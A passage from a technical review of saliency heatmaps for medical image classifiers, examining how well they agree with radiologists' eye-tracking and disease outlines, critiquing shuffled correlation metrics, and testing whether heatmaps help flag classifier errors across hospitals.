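| "There's no fluid in the lower corners." | Blank corners, whether or not the network used them |
| "It looked the same last year." | Nothing, because the classifier did not receive the earlier X-ray |
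| "The request mentions high blood pressure, which would fit." | Nothing, because the history is not in the image |
| "Fluid around the heart can look like this, but the outline seems wrong for that." | A second map over the same heart, if the classifier has a label for that diagnosis |
| "It isn't urgent, but she should have an ultrasound of the heart." | Nothing, because red marks influence on the score and not danger to the patient |

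The second step shows why highlighting the right place is not enough. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest. Here the ratio is 16/29, or 0.55. In a patient whose chest is 33 cm wide, a heart of the same size would have a ratio of 0.48 and count as normal. A map could highlight the heart in both patients, even though the radiologist would reach opposite conclusions.

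An attribution method that kept negative values could mark the lower corners of the lungs as evidence against fluid, but it would not show that their sharpness was the evidence. Other gaps come from the classifier rather than the map. The map correctly omits last year's X-ray because the classifier never received it, but without that X-ray the classifier cannot use the radiologist's reason for thinking the condition stable.

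Toonsi (2018), in *Radiology Expertise in Diagnosing Frontal and Lateral Chest Radiographs*, had 12 experts and 11 novices read 42 chest X-ray cases while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and also collected think-aloud protocols. The two groups mentioned a similar number of items. However, after recognising that a patient had had a breast removed, more of the experts than the novices looked for signs that surgeons had also removed lymph nodes from the armpit. A missing breast usually makes one side of the chest look darker, so the reader has to compare the two sides to notice that it is missing. The experts then looked at the armpit because of what they knew about cancer surgery.

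Toonsi's results also suggest that the severity of a disease affects what experts report. Novices' most common false alarm was a blunted lower corner of the lung, a sign of fluid, while experts' was an opacity in the lung. Toonsi suggests that experts were watching for serious diseases that appear as opacities. If so, they accepted some false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous case, and what they reported depended on the consequences for the patient as well as on the image.

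Clinical history and hindsight can both change what a doctor sees. Morita and colleagues cite research by Geoffrey Norman's group in which notes about a patient's previous disease strongly influenced the features that readers perceived. Lesgold's group wrote that radiologists who find a tumour can sometimes see its beginnings on an earlier X-ray that had passed as normal. A classifier would produce the same heatmap as before from the unchanged image, but the radiologist now has a reason to see disease there.

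Clinicians can describe an abnormality correctly and still be unable to tell which disease caused it. Azevedo reports that Erika Rogers found this when she studied eight residents and two staff members reading seven chest X-rays. The readers used related findings to support one diagnosis and details of the main finding to rule out others. A heatmap that marked the main finding perfectly would still leave the clinician to choose between diagnoses.

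### Inferring reasons from gaze

Think-aloud data is slow to collect. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* presents RadGazeIntent, a model that tries to infer a radiologist's purpose from eye movements instead. It takes the X-ray and the sequence of fixations, and predicts which of 13 findings the radiologist was checking for at each fixation.

Nobody had asked the radiologists what they were checking for. The developers constructed the answers from the gaze recordings and dictated reports in two existing datasets, REFLACX and the one by Karargyris and colleagues. Software assigned each sentence of a report to a finding. The developers then labelled the fixations in three ways, each based on a different assumption about how radiologists search:

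- In the exploration version, a radiologist considers all the findings at once. Every fixation before the end of a sentence counts towards that sentence's finding.
- In the checklist version, a radiologist looks for one finding at a time, so each finding has its own time window.
- In the hybrid version, the first second is an overview that counts towards every finding, and the checklist windows apply after that.

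Suppose a radiologist finishes saying that the heart is enlarged after 10 seconds, and that there is fluid in the chest after 16 seconds. If the checklist windows run from 6 to 10 seconds and from 11 to 16 seconds, three fixations receive these labels:

| Time of fixation | Exploration | Checklist | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | heart and fluid | none | heart and fluid |
| 8 seconds | heart and fluid | heart | heart |
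| 14 seconds | fluid | fluid | fluid |

RadGazeIntent reached F1 scores between 67% and 72% across the two datasets and three versions, higher than the models it was compared with. It scored slightly higher on the checklist labels than on the exploration labels, but the difference within each dataset was under three percentage points. Since the model can learn three conflicting sets of labels about equally well, its scores are not evidence that any of them describes what radiologists were thinking.

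The labels also omit anything a radiologist checked but left out of the report. If the radiologist looked at the collarbone for a fracture, found none and said nothing, no label records that check. The developers acknowledge that they cannot observe intention directly and that some fixations may have no specific diagnostic purpose. A stronger test would compare the predictions with what radiologists say when they watch recordings of their own gaze, as in the study by Aoki and colleagues. Those accounts have weaknesses too, but they would not depend on the timing rules used to create the labels.

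### What clinicians say about highlighted images

In Azevedo's mammography study, each participant read five cases on ordinary mammograms and five on mammograms with the findings highlighted, which resembles reading with an overlay. Both staff radiologists and residents used more reasoning steps on the highlighted cases. They may have had more to reason about once the search was over, or they may have had to work out why each place was marked. The researchers had marked real findings, whereas a clinician has to judge whether an AI heatmap is right.

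Clinicians' comments on AI heatmaps suggest that they treat the highlighting as a reason for the AI's output when it covers a sign they recognise, as the radiologist who captioned CheXNet's maps did. The physicians who studied heatmaps of heart recordings had no such sign to recognise and found no clinical reason in the highlighting. All of them were commenting for research and did not have to make a decision about a patient.

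*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to their own reading, which was extra work that radiologists in the other two departments did not do.

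## Do heatmaps agree with where clinicians look?

Researchers have seldom measured how well heatmaps agree with clinicians' gaze, though they have had both for the same medical images for years. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues believed their 2021 comparison was the first for chest X-rays. They concluded that, after correcting for the places radiologists look at on every X-ray, a heatmap can match a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's does, but their figures support a weaker claim. Their best heatmap picked out the places that drew extra attention slightly better than chance on abnormal X-rays and no better than chance on normal ones.

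### The comparison on 91 chest X-rays

The gaze recordings came from REFLACX. Most X-rays there had only one reader, but all five radiologists read the same images in two trial rounds, 59 in the first and 50 in the second, according to the journal version, *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The comparison used the 91 X-rays that had eye recordings from all five.

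The heatmaps came from two convolutional classifiers that score 14 labels. One was an ordinary network, and the other had attention gates, which compute a mask from the network's own feature maps and multiply them by it, so that some places count for less in the final score. The gates did not improve the diagnoses; the average AUC was 0.769 with them and 0.774 without.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had to merge Grad-CAM's 14 maps into one before they could compare it with a reading. They tried averaging only the maps for labels the classifier considered present, weighting each map by its label's predicted probability, and averaging all 14 equally. The equal average scored best on every measure.

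They also set two baselines for judging the heatmaps' scores. The upper one was an interobserver baseline. They averaged the gaze maps of four radiologists, measured how well the fifth radiologist's map matched the average, and repeated this with each radiologist left out in turn. They scored the heatmaps against the same four-person averages. The lower baseline was a filled-in outline of the lungs, including the heart and diaphragm, which shows where the chest is but contains no information about disease.

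### Correcting for the places radiologists always look

Their first measure was normalised cross-correlation (NCC), which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two pictures:

$$\mathrm{NCC}(a,b)=\frac{1}{P-1}\sum_{p}\frac{a(p)-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{b(p)-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $a(p)$ and $b(p)$ are the values of the two maps at pixel $p$, $P$ is the number of pixels, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each map's average and standard deviation.

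By this measure, the lung outline had a correlation of 0.637 with the four radiologists' gaze, compared with 0.632 for the fifth radiologist and 0.437 for the best Grad-CAM map. The outline, which anyone could trace without medical training, therefore did as well as an expert and much better than the heatmap. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues rightly concluded that plain correlation on chest X-rays mostly measures whether a map covers the lungs.

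The second measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that the heatmap is higher at a random point where the radiologists looked than at a random point anywhere in the image. On this measure, the fifth radiologist (0.790) scored higher than the outline (0.735), but the outline still scored higher than every heatmap.

Both measures have a "shuffled" version that corrects for centre bias. To make the correction, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues lined up the lungs and hearts in all the X-rays and averaged the gaze into a single centre-bias map. Shuffled correlation is a subtraction:

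$$\mathrm{sNCC}=\mathrm{NCC}(\text{gaze},\text{map})-\mathrm{NCC}(\text{centre bias},\text{map})$$

Shuffled AUC still takes the first point from the gaze on this X-ray, but it takes the second from the centre-bias map instead of from the whole image. A heatmap can then score above 0.5 only if its values are higher where this X-ray drew more gaze than usual.

The two corrections are easier to compare on an invented X-ray with six areas, four in the lungs and one over each shoulder. Suppose radiologists usually spend three seconds on each lung area and none on the shoulders. This patient has pneumonia in one lung area, so they spend six seconds there and two on each of the other three lung areas. The table shows the scores for four possible heatmaps, with ties counted as half in the AUC.

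| What the heatmap colours | Correlation with gaze on this X-ray | Correlation with usual gaze | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pneumonia | 0.894 | 0.316 | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| All four lung areas | 0.707 | 1.000 | −0.293 | 0.500 |
| One healthy lung area | 0.000 | 0.316 | −0.316 | 0.458 |
| One shoulder | −0.447 | −0.632 | 0.185 | 0.500 |

Both corrections work as intended for the first three maps, but the last row shows a weakness in shuffled correlation. The map in that row colours only a shoulder, where nobody looked, yet it gets a positive score because it matches the usual gaze even less than it matches the gaze on this X-ray. Shuffled AUC scores the same map at chance level.

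### Testing the claim of a tie

The next table gives the real results for the most important maps. The paper does not report the second column of figures. Because the shuffled score is the first correlation minus the second, we can calculate the second by subtracting the shuffled score from the first. For the outline, this gives 0.637 − (−0.187) = 0.824.

| Map | Correlation with gaze | Correlation with centre bias | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
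|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth radiologist | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Lung outline | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM, no gates | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, attention gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 | 0.529 |

The claim that heatmaps match gaze as well as radiologists match one another rests on scores of 0.029 for the heatmaps (last row) and 0.028 for the radiologists (first row), on a scale from −2 to 2. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues write that the maps "excel at highlighting the specific areas" that radiologists look at more than usual on each X-ray. But a map of random noise would score 0, which is only 0.028 lower than a radiologist and higher than the Grad-CAM map from the ordinary network.

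The recovered column shows why the scores tie. The fifth radiologist's gaze correlates strongly with both the gaze on this X-ray and the usual gaze, while the gated Grad-CAM map correlates weakly with both. In each case, subtracting one correlation from the other leaves almost nothing, so the shuffled score doesn't separate strong agreement from weak. If someone blurred a radiologist's gaze map with noise until both correlations fell by half, to 0.316 and 0.302, the shuffled score would still be 0.014.

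Adding the attention gates also lowered the heatmap's correlation with the radiologists' gaze, from 0.437 to 0.343. The shuffled score rose because the correlation with centre bias fell further, from 0.504 to 0.314. Some of that rise may be a genuine improvement, but some may have come from colour at the edges of the chest, as with the shoulder in the invented example.

Shuffled AUC is less prone to this problem, and on it the fifth radiologist scored higher than the gated Grad-CAM map. The radiologist scored 0.558 and the heatmap 0.529, with confidence intervals that do not overlap (0.547 to 0.568 and 0.521 to 0.538). Chance is 0.5, so the heatmap's margin over chance was half the radiologist's. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists did clearly better here, and take this as a sign that the two measures capture different qualities. Their conclusion still follows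 the other measure, on which the heatmap and the radiologist tied.

The heatmap's small margin over chance came from the abnormal X-rays. On the 74 X-rays in which most of the radiologists had marked something, it reached a shuffled AUC of 0.538, compared with 0.566 for the fifth radiologist. The interval around the heatmap's score, 0.529 to 0.548, excludes chance (0.5), so the heatmap carried some information about where radiologists looked on these particular X-rays. On the 17 normal X-rays, it scored 0.497, while the radiologists still agreed slightly with one another, at 0.532.

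On the normal X-rays, the fifth radiologist had a shuffled correlation of −0.056, which means that the usual gaze pattern predicted where this radiologist looked better than four colleagues' gaze on the same image did. The heatmap scored slightly higher, at −0.047, although the other measure puts it at chance. Because the radiologist scored worse than random noise, shuffled correlation on these images cannot show that a model has reached expert level.

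The winning heatmap is also not one that a doctor would normally see. It averages the maps for all 14 labels, including those the classifier predicted to be absent, so it does not explain any single output. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that it did best because radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those a patient does not have. That is plausible, but it would mean the map scored well because it resembled a general search. When they averaged only the maps for labels that the gated classifier predicted to be present, which comes closer to explaining its diagnosis, the shuffled correlation fell from 0.029 to −0.002 and the shuffled AUC from 0.529 to 0.512.

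### Agreement when the classifier is right

*Do You See What I See?* (Kim, Zhou and Lipton, 2021) compared gaze recordings with heatmaps that several attribution methods produced for chest X-ray classifiers. Across the methods, the heatmaps resembled the gaze more when the classifier's prediction was correct than when it was incorrect. Even if agreement is weak overall, a heatmap that matches gaze poorly could therefore warn that the classifier has made a mistake.

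This is probably the most encouraging result for heatmaps in the gaze literature, but the difficulty of the X-rays may explain it. A large white patch is easy for a classifier to recognise and keeps a radiologist's gaze in one place, while a faint patch is harder to classify and leaves the gaze more scattered. The agreement would then depend on the difficulty of the X-ray, which a doctor could judge without a heatmap. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions on equally difficult X-rays would test this explanation.

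A difference in averages may also be too small to help with one patient. Suppose similarity to gaze is normally distributed, with an average of 0.45 for correct predictions and 0.35 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If you picked one correct and one wrong prediction at random, the correct one's heatmap would match gaze better only 64% of the time. In the clinic, the doctor also has no gaze map to compare with and must judge the heatmap by eye.

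Kim and colleagues also pooled the maps for each label and compared anatomical regions. For most labels, the radiologist's gaze and the classifiers' maps often favoured similar regions, even though the maps for single X-rays visibly varied. A classifier could produce this agreement by learning where each disease usually appears. If it always highlighted the heart when it reported an enlarged heart, it would agree with the radiologist over the whole dataset, regardless of which parts of the image it had used for a given patient. According to the review by Moradizeyveh and colleagues, the gaze came from one person, so there was no second reader to show how much agreement to expect.

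Agreement can be poor even when the classifier is right. *Improving Disease Classification Performance and Explainability of Deep Learning Models in Radiology* (2022) tests the two-branch design of Karargyris and colleagues, which produces both a gaze map and a diagnosis. The Grad-CAM maps did not overlap well with the radiologist's gaze, even though training had pushed the network towards it. The paper's examples include cases of pneumonia and heart failure that the network had classified correctly. The overlap was judged by eye, not measured.

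### Faces, retinas and tissue slides

Clinical geneticists diagnose many inherited conditions partly from a patient's face, and clinicians already use software that does the same. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier relies on the parts of the face that geneticists look at. They recorded the eye movements of 22 clinicians and 22 people without clinical training as they viewed 16 photographs of children and teenagers for seven seconds each. Ten photographs each showed a person with a different genetic condition, and six showed unaffected people. After each photograph, the viewers said whether the person had a genetic condition and, if so, which one.

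Duong and colleagues made the classifier's heatmaps by occlusion, moving a 20-by-20-pixel box across the face in steps of ten pixels. They dropped one photograph because the classifier gave the true condition a probability of only 0.0005, so covering part of the face could hardly lower it further.

They handled centre bias differently from the chest X-ray study. Everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth, so they subtracted the average gaze over all the photographs from each gaze map. They then kept only the strongest parts of the gaze map and the saliency map, so that each covered about 7% of the face. Matching the areas matters because a saliency map usually has some colour almost everywhere, and a larger coloured area overlaps more with any gaze map.

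The researchers compared the two patches by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. Identical patches score 1 and patches that don't overlap score 0. The average IoU was 0.15 between the classifier and the clinicians who had recognised that the person was affected. It was 0.10 when only the strongest 3.5% of the face was kept. The IoU between clinicians and non-clinicians who had answered correctly was 0.47.

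Two patches of equal size share about 26% of their area at an IoU of 0.15 and about 64% at an IoU of 0.47. If each patch covered 7% of a face and was placed at random, the IoU would be about 0.04. The classifier and the clinicians therefore agreed more than they would by chance, but far less than the two groups of people agreed with each other.

The classifier and the clinicians had slightly different tasks, which could account for part of the gap. The saliency map was for a specific condition, such as Williams syndrome, while clinicians counted as successful if they recognised that the person had any genetic condition. For the Williams photograph, 17 of the 22 clinicians did so, but only four named the syndrome. The average gaze for that photograph therefore comes mostly from clinicians who recognised a genetic condition but did not identify which one. The comparison is fairer for Down syndrome,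 which 18 clinicians named.

The human benchmark of 0.47 is also probably higher than a single clinician would score against the other clinicians, because it compares two group averages, and averaging removes personal habits. Duong and colleagues subtracted the usual gaze from the human maps but made no similar adjustment to the saliency maps, which could lower the score of a classifier that relied on the eyes in every face. They warn against generalising from so few photographs and from one combination of classifier and attribution method. Even so, the gap is large and in the same direction as the shuffled AUC result on chest X-rays.

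There is less evidence from other specialties. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on retinal images, but criticise it for lacking a strong baseline for viewing habits. In pathology, *MMNavAgent* (2026) presents a model that examines tissue slides at several magnifications, and shows its heatmaps beside eye-tracking data. The paper reports good alignment but gives no score. It also counts highlighted areas outside the gaze in the model's favour if one of two pathologists had marked them as important, so both agreement and disagreement with the gaze could count as success.

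Most recent work that combines gaze with medical AI uses the gaze to train models rather than to check heatmaps. The studies that *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* lists for brain tumours, knee X-rays and glaucoma do this. But the data for proper comparisons is growing. *GazeXPErT* (2026) provides expert eye tracking on PET/CT scans of cancer patients, and *PathoGaze1.0* (2025) records pathologists' eye movements, how they moved around the slide and what they decided.

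### What a fair comparison would need

A heatmap for pneumonia should be compared with where radiologists looked while judging pneumonia, because a gaze map of the whole reading mixes the places they looked for different findings. In the recordings behind *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, radiologists looked across both lungs when they assessed an opacity, but concentrated on the tops and outer edges of the lungs when they checked for a collapsed lung.

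*Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* shows one way to separate fixations by finding in the REFLACX recordings, using the time at which the radiologist mentions each finding. In one of the versions tested, the window opens five seconds before the first mention, or at the start of the previous sentence if that is later, and closes when the sentence with the mention begins. For example, if a radiologist starts one sentence at 9 seconds and the next at 12, then says "effusion" at 13, the window runs from 9 to 12 seconds, because the previous sentence began after the 8-second mark. All fixations in those three seconds go into the gaze map for effusion (fluid around the lungs). The maps were made to train classifiers, but they could also be compared with Grad-CAM maps for the same labels.

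Timing rules of this kind depend on how closely looking and speaking are linked. Pham (2025) argues in *GazeSearch* that fixations in existing datasets often do not line up with the findings in the report, and proposes a dataset of searches for specific findings. Giving the reader a single question from the start would be cleaner still. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024) comes close to this. Radiologists and models searched simulated 3D breast images for a mass or for tiny calcium deposits. For the 27 simulated breasts that contained neither, the researchers took the 1% of locations where a model responded most strongly and measured how much of the radiologists' looking time fell there. With no target present, any agreement has to come from suspicious-looking healthy tissue. The response maps show how strongly a model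 responds to each location as a possible target, so they are not attribution maps, but a study of heatmaps could copy the design.

Controls for centre bias take little effort to add. In colonoscopy, *endoExplain* (2026) scores random heatmaps and a round spot in the middle of the image alongside five attribution methods, though it compares them with lesion outlines, not gaze. For chest X-rays, the lung outline and the average gaze map are stronger controls. Researchers can also compare each heatmap with the gaze on a different patient's X-ray. If the match is as good as with the gaze on the same patient's X-ray, the heatmap reflects anatomy that all patients share.

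The number of readers affects the results more than it may seem. If every pair of radiologists has the same correlation $\rho$, then one radiologist's correlation with the average of $n$ others is

$$r_n=\frac{\rho\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.632 between one radiologist's gaze and the average of four others, which implies that two radiologists correlate at about 0.50. The same radiologist would reach 0.68 against the average of 12 colleagues and 0.71 against that of an unlimited number, because averaging removes individual quirks and eye-tracker errors. Averaging more readers also raises heatmap scores. The ungated Grad-CAM map that scored 0.437 against four readers would score only about 0.35 against one, so results from single-reader datasets look worse than they should.

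This also affects the supposed tie. The centre-bias map averages many more readings than the four behind each gaze map, so it is less noisy, which gives it an advantage in the subtraction. By the same rough formula, with unlimited readers the fifth radiologist's shuffled correlation would rise from 0.028 to about 0.10 and the gated Grad-CAM map's from 0.029 to about 0.07, putting the radiologist ahead on this measure too. This estimate applies the formula to averages over 91 X-rays, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

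The 91 X-rays come from the trial rounds of REFLACX, before the researchers began recalibrating the eye tracker every 25 cases, so some of the noise is avoidable. The radiologists also disagreed about the findings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report agreement of 0.36 for consolidation in the first round and 0.50 in the second, after the radiologists had discussed their differences. Radiologists who disagree about whether a patient has a consolidation may well look at different places.

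In *Chest X-ray visual saliency modeling*, a study led from Cardiff University, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 13 radiologists reading 191 chest X-rays. The magazine Welsh Country puts the total at more than 100,000 eye movements. The researchers used the recordings to train CXRSalNet, a model that predicts where radiologists will look, so its score doesn't measure whether a classifier's heatmap agrees with gaze. But someone could run an ordinary classifier on the same X-rays, compute a heatmap for each finding, and compare it with the gaze of 13 readers instead of five.

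## Do heatmaps mark the disease, and do they show what the model used?

A radiologist's gaze covers the evidence for a diagnosis along with everything that had to be ruled out, so it is hard to judge a heatmap against it. A radiologist's outline of the disease avoids this problem. In tests on chest X-rays, the heatmaps of ordinary classifiers fall on the outlined disease fairly often, but much less often than another radiologist's mark does. Even a heatmap in the right place may not show what the model used. To find out, researchers have to change the image or the network and see whether the output and the heatmap change too.

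### Scoring a map against an outline

Most studies use one of two scores. One is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map's hot region and the outline, divided by their combined area. Duong and colleagues used it for faces. With a hot region of 30 cm², an outline of 20 cm² and a shared area of 15 cm², the IoU is 15/(30 + 20 − 15), or 0.43. The other score, the pointing game, uses only the hottest point of the map. A point inside the outline counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of findings with a hit. A map with its hottest point on a tumour and an almost equally hot point on the collarbone therefore scores as well as one that marks the tumour alone.

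Maps score badly on small lesions by both measures, even when they are as good as the network's grid allows. Suppose the grid has 10 by 10 cells and the X-ray is 35 cm wide, so each cell is a 3.5 cm square. A nodule 1 cm across has an area of about 0.8 cm², while the cell around it covers about 12 cm². If the map highlights only that cell, the IoU is 0.06. Enlarging the map in the standard way leaves its peak at the centre of the cell, which falls inside the nodule only about 6% of the time if the nodule can lie anywhere in the cell.

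Most later work builds on a 2022 comparison in which Adriel Saporta's group tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on chest X-rays from Stanford. According to AuntMinnie's radiology trade article *Solving the 'black box'*, the group used three types of convolutional network and 10 findings, and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network type. One set of radiologists supplied the reference outlines, and others marked the same findings independently as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven located disease less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. A collapsed lung, for example, may show only as a thin crescent of air along the chest wall, which is too fine a shape for a blurry heatmap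 to trace.

The Stanford outlines have since become a common test for newer models. Gosai, Kavishwar and McNamara (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, drew a grid over each X-ray and asked general-purpose AI models to give the coordinates of the disease. Averaged over nine findings, GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, GPT-4 39.1%, and MedGemma, Google's medical model, 17.7%. A convolutional network built for the task reached 59.9% and radiologists 80.1%. Newer models may well do better. However, a model's ability to locate the disease when asked doesn't show that it used that location for its diagnosis.

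### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on X-rays from other NIH patients, on the Stanford X-rays, and on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi.

For 520 findings at Stanford, some radiologists drew outlines and others marked points. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The radiologists' points fell inside for 88.8%, missing some outlines because the two groups of radiologists sometimes disagreed.

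*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer presents its own radiology model, offers the usual defence of low scores. It calls overlap "the wrong yardstick for an attention map", because a model can use the right anatomical region without its map tracing the edge of the lesion. That is a fair objection to IoU, but it has less force against the pointing game, which ignores edges.

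Coarse grids and small lesions can't explain much of the gap at Stanford either. Only 10 of the 720 X-rays showed a lung mass or nodule, whereas 220 showed an enlarged heart and 233 showed atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. The transformer's maps had 20 by 20 cells, four times as many as the convolutional network's, but still hit less often. However, Grad-CAM is poorly suited to transformers. Chapagai and colleagues also computed maps with LIME, which hides random combinations of image segments, and SHAP, which here compared each X-ray with a set of others. For the transformer, these two methods agreed reasonably well with each other but hardly at all with Grad-CAM. The transformer's low hit rate may therefore reflect the limits of Grad-CAM more than which parts of the X-rays the transformer used.

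The results varied widely by finding. At NIH, the convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts. In Hanoi, they hit 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the thin lining around the lungs. *XBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for seven models that learned to match X-rays with text. Their maps located large findings reasonably well and small or diffuse ones much worse.

The convolutional network's heatmaps also located the disease more often when the network had detected it. At Stanford, its hit rate was 68.7% for findings it flagged and 54.1% for all outlined findings, as we should expect if its correct flags are based on the disease. The transformer's hit rate was lower for flagged findings (15.1%) than for all outlined findings (36.8%).

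### Maps that mark the usual place

As in the comparisons with gaze, a map can score well by marking where a disease usually appears. The heart's position varies little between patients. Fluid collects at the bottom of the chest when a patient stands, so a map that always coloured the lower corners for fluid would often be right without containing any information about the individual patient.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested heatmaps in an audit that MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, accepted in 2026. The New Indian Express reports that the heatmaps came from four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the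 researchers compared the maps with simple anatomical templates, which mark where a finding usually appears. On typical cases, none of the models located the disease more accurately than the templates did. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation that depended on the image, but only on atypical cases, where the disease was far from its usual place.

Atypical cases are more informative because a template and a good reader point to different places. If scar tissue traps fluid halfway up the chest, a template for fluid colours the wrong area, so a map that colours the right one must have used information from this patient's X-ray. An average over a whole dataset can make a template seem as accurate as a skilled reader, because most of the cases are typical.

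The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told the newspaper that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Removing the diagnostic information made localisation worse, which supports this explanation. A diagnosis such as "effusion" already indicates roughly where to colour. Gosai and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4, which did well on findings with a fixed anatomical location and poorly on those that can occur anywhere.

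Two radiologists also rated the maps, on 124 cases according to the Russian report. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped more with the outlines, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that a radiologist needs to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broad map can be more useful than a tight one. It is also possible that the radiologists preferred broad maps because these seldom leave the disease out, and people may mind extra colour less than a map that narrowly misses the disease. A developer who optimised for overlap would have chosen the model that the radiologists liked less. With only two raters, though, the preference could be personal taste.

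Experts can also rate heatmaps highly when the model isn't very good. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) presents a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its heatmaps from 1 to 5 and gave 54.3% of them a 4 or 5, which counted as clinically acceptable. In a separate check on 100 X-rays, the model's urgency levels agreed with a radiologist's hardly better than chance (0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

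### Whether the map separates right from wrong

When a classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy patient, the map can't be judged on whether it marks the disease, because there is none. A hospital wants to know whether the maps for such false alarms look different from the maps for correct reports. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with 303,768 decisions per model, one for each combination of X-ray and finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive reports, or flags, were wrong, depending on the model and site.

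They needed a measure of plausibility that a computer could calculate without knowing the diagnosis. Software outlined the region of the chest that contains the lungs and heart, and they computed

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total value inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

Anatomical enrichment, $E$, is the share of the map's total value that falls in the chest region divided by the share of the picture that region covers. If the chest region covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the map's value, $E$ is 1.5. A map with the same value everywhere has an $E$ of 1.

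The next table gives the convolutional network's results. The middle columns give the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence here means how far the network's output was above the threshold for a flag.

| Site | Wrong flags | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
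| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the last column, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the model's confidence and how much its output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted the detector on NIH patients, with and without enrichment, and used it at all three sites. Enrichment barely changed the detector's performance at NIH and worsened it in Hanoi. For the transformer, the changes were between 0.000 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

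The detector did harm in Hanoi because it had learned at NIH to treat a concentrated map as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct. At NIH, wrong flags had slightly more concentrated maps than correct flags with the same confidence. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings that the network flagged at each site, because within single findings enrichment was close to chance in both places. A doctor who had learned at one hospital which maps to distrust could misjudge the maps at another.

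If the hospitals in Hanoi had kept only the half of the flags with the highest confidence, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment in the same way would have raised the share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility, though. It does not distinguish a map on healthy lung from one on a tumour, and would detect only maps that stray to the shoulders, the neck or the edge of the image. The convolutional network's maps rarely did, with fewer than 3% of its flags having an enrichment below 1. A radiologist would also ask whether the highlighted spot looks diseased, and we can't tell from this study whether that judgement separates right from wrong flags. The NIH labels are also somewhat noisy because software extracted them from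 reports, so some of the "wrong" flags were probably correct.

One result favours maps. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labels from each site, enrichment helped find diseases the classifiers had missed, with gains of 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than healthy X-rays, as if the network had detected the disease but too weakly to report it. A hospital would need several hundred X-rays with reliable labels to use this method, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use them to adjust the classifier's thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network found only 0.8% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) with its NIH threshold, although it still ranked patients with oedema well above most others.

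### Why the map adds so little to the score

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues had pointed out that the cells of a class activation map add up to the class score if the network averages its last channels over the grid (global average pooling). For a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, the exact relation is

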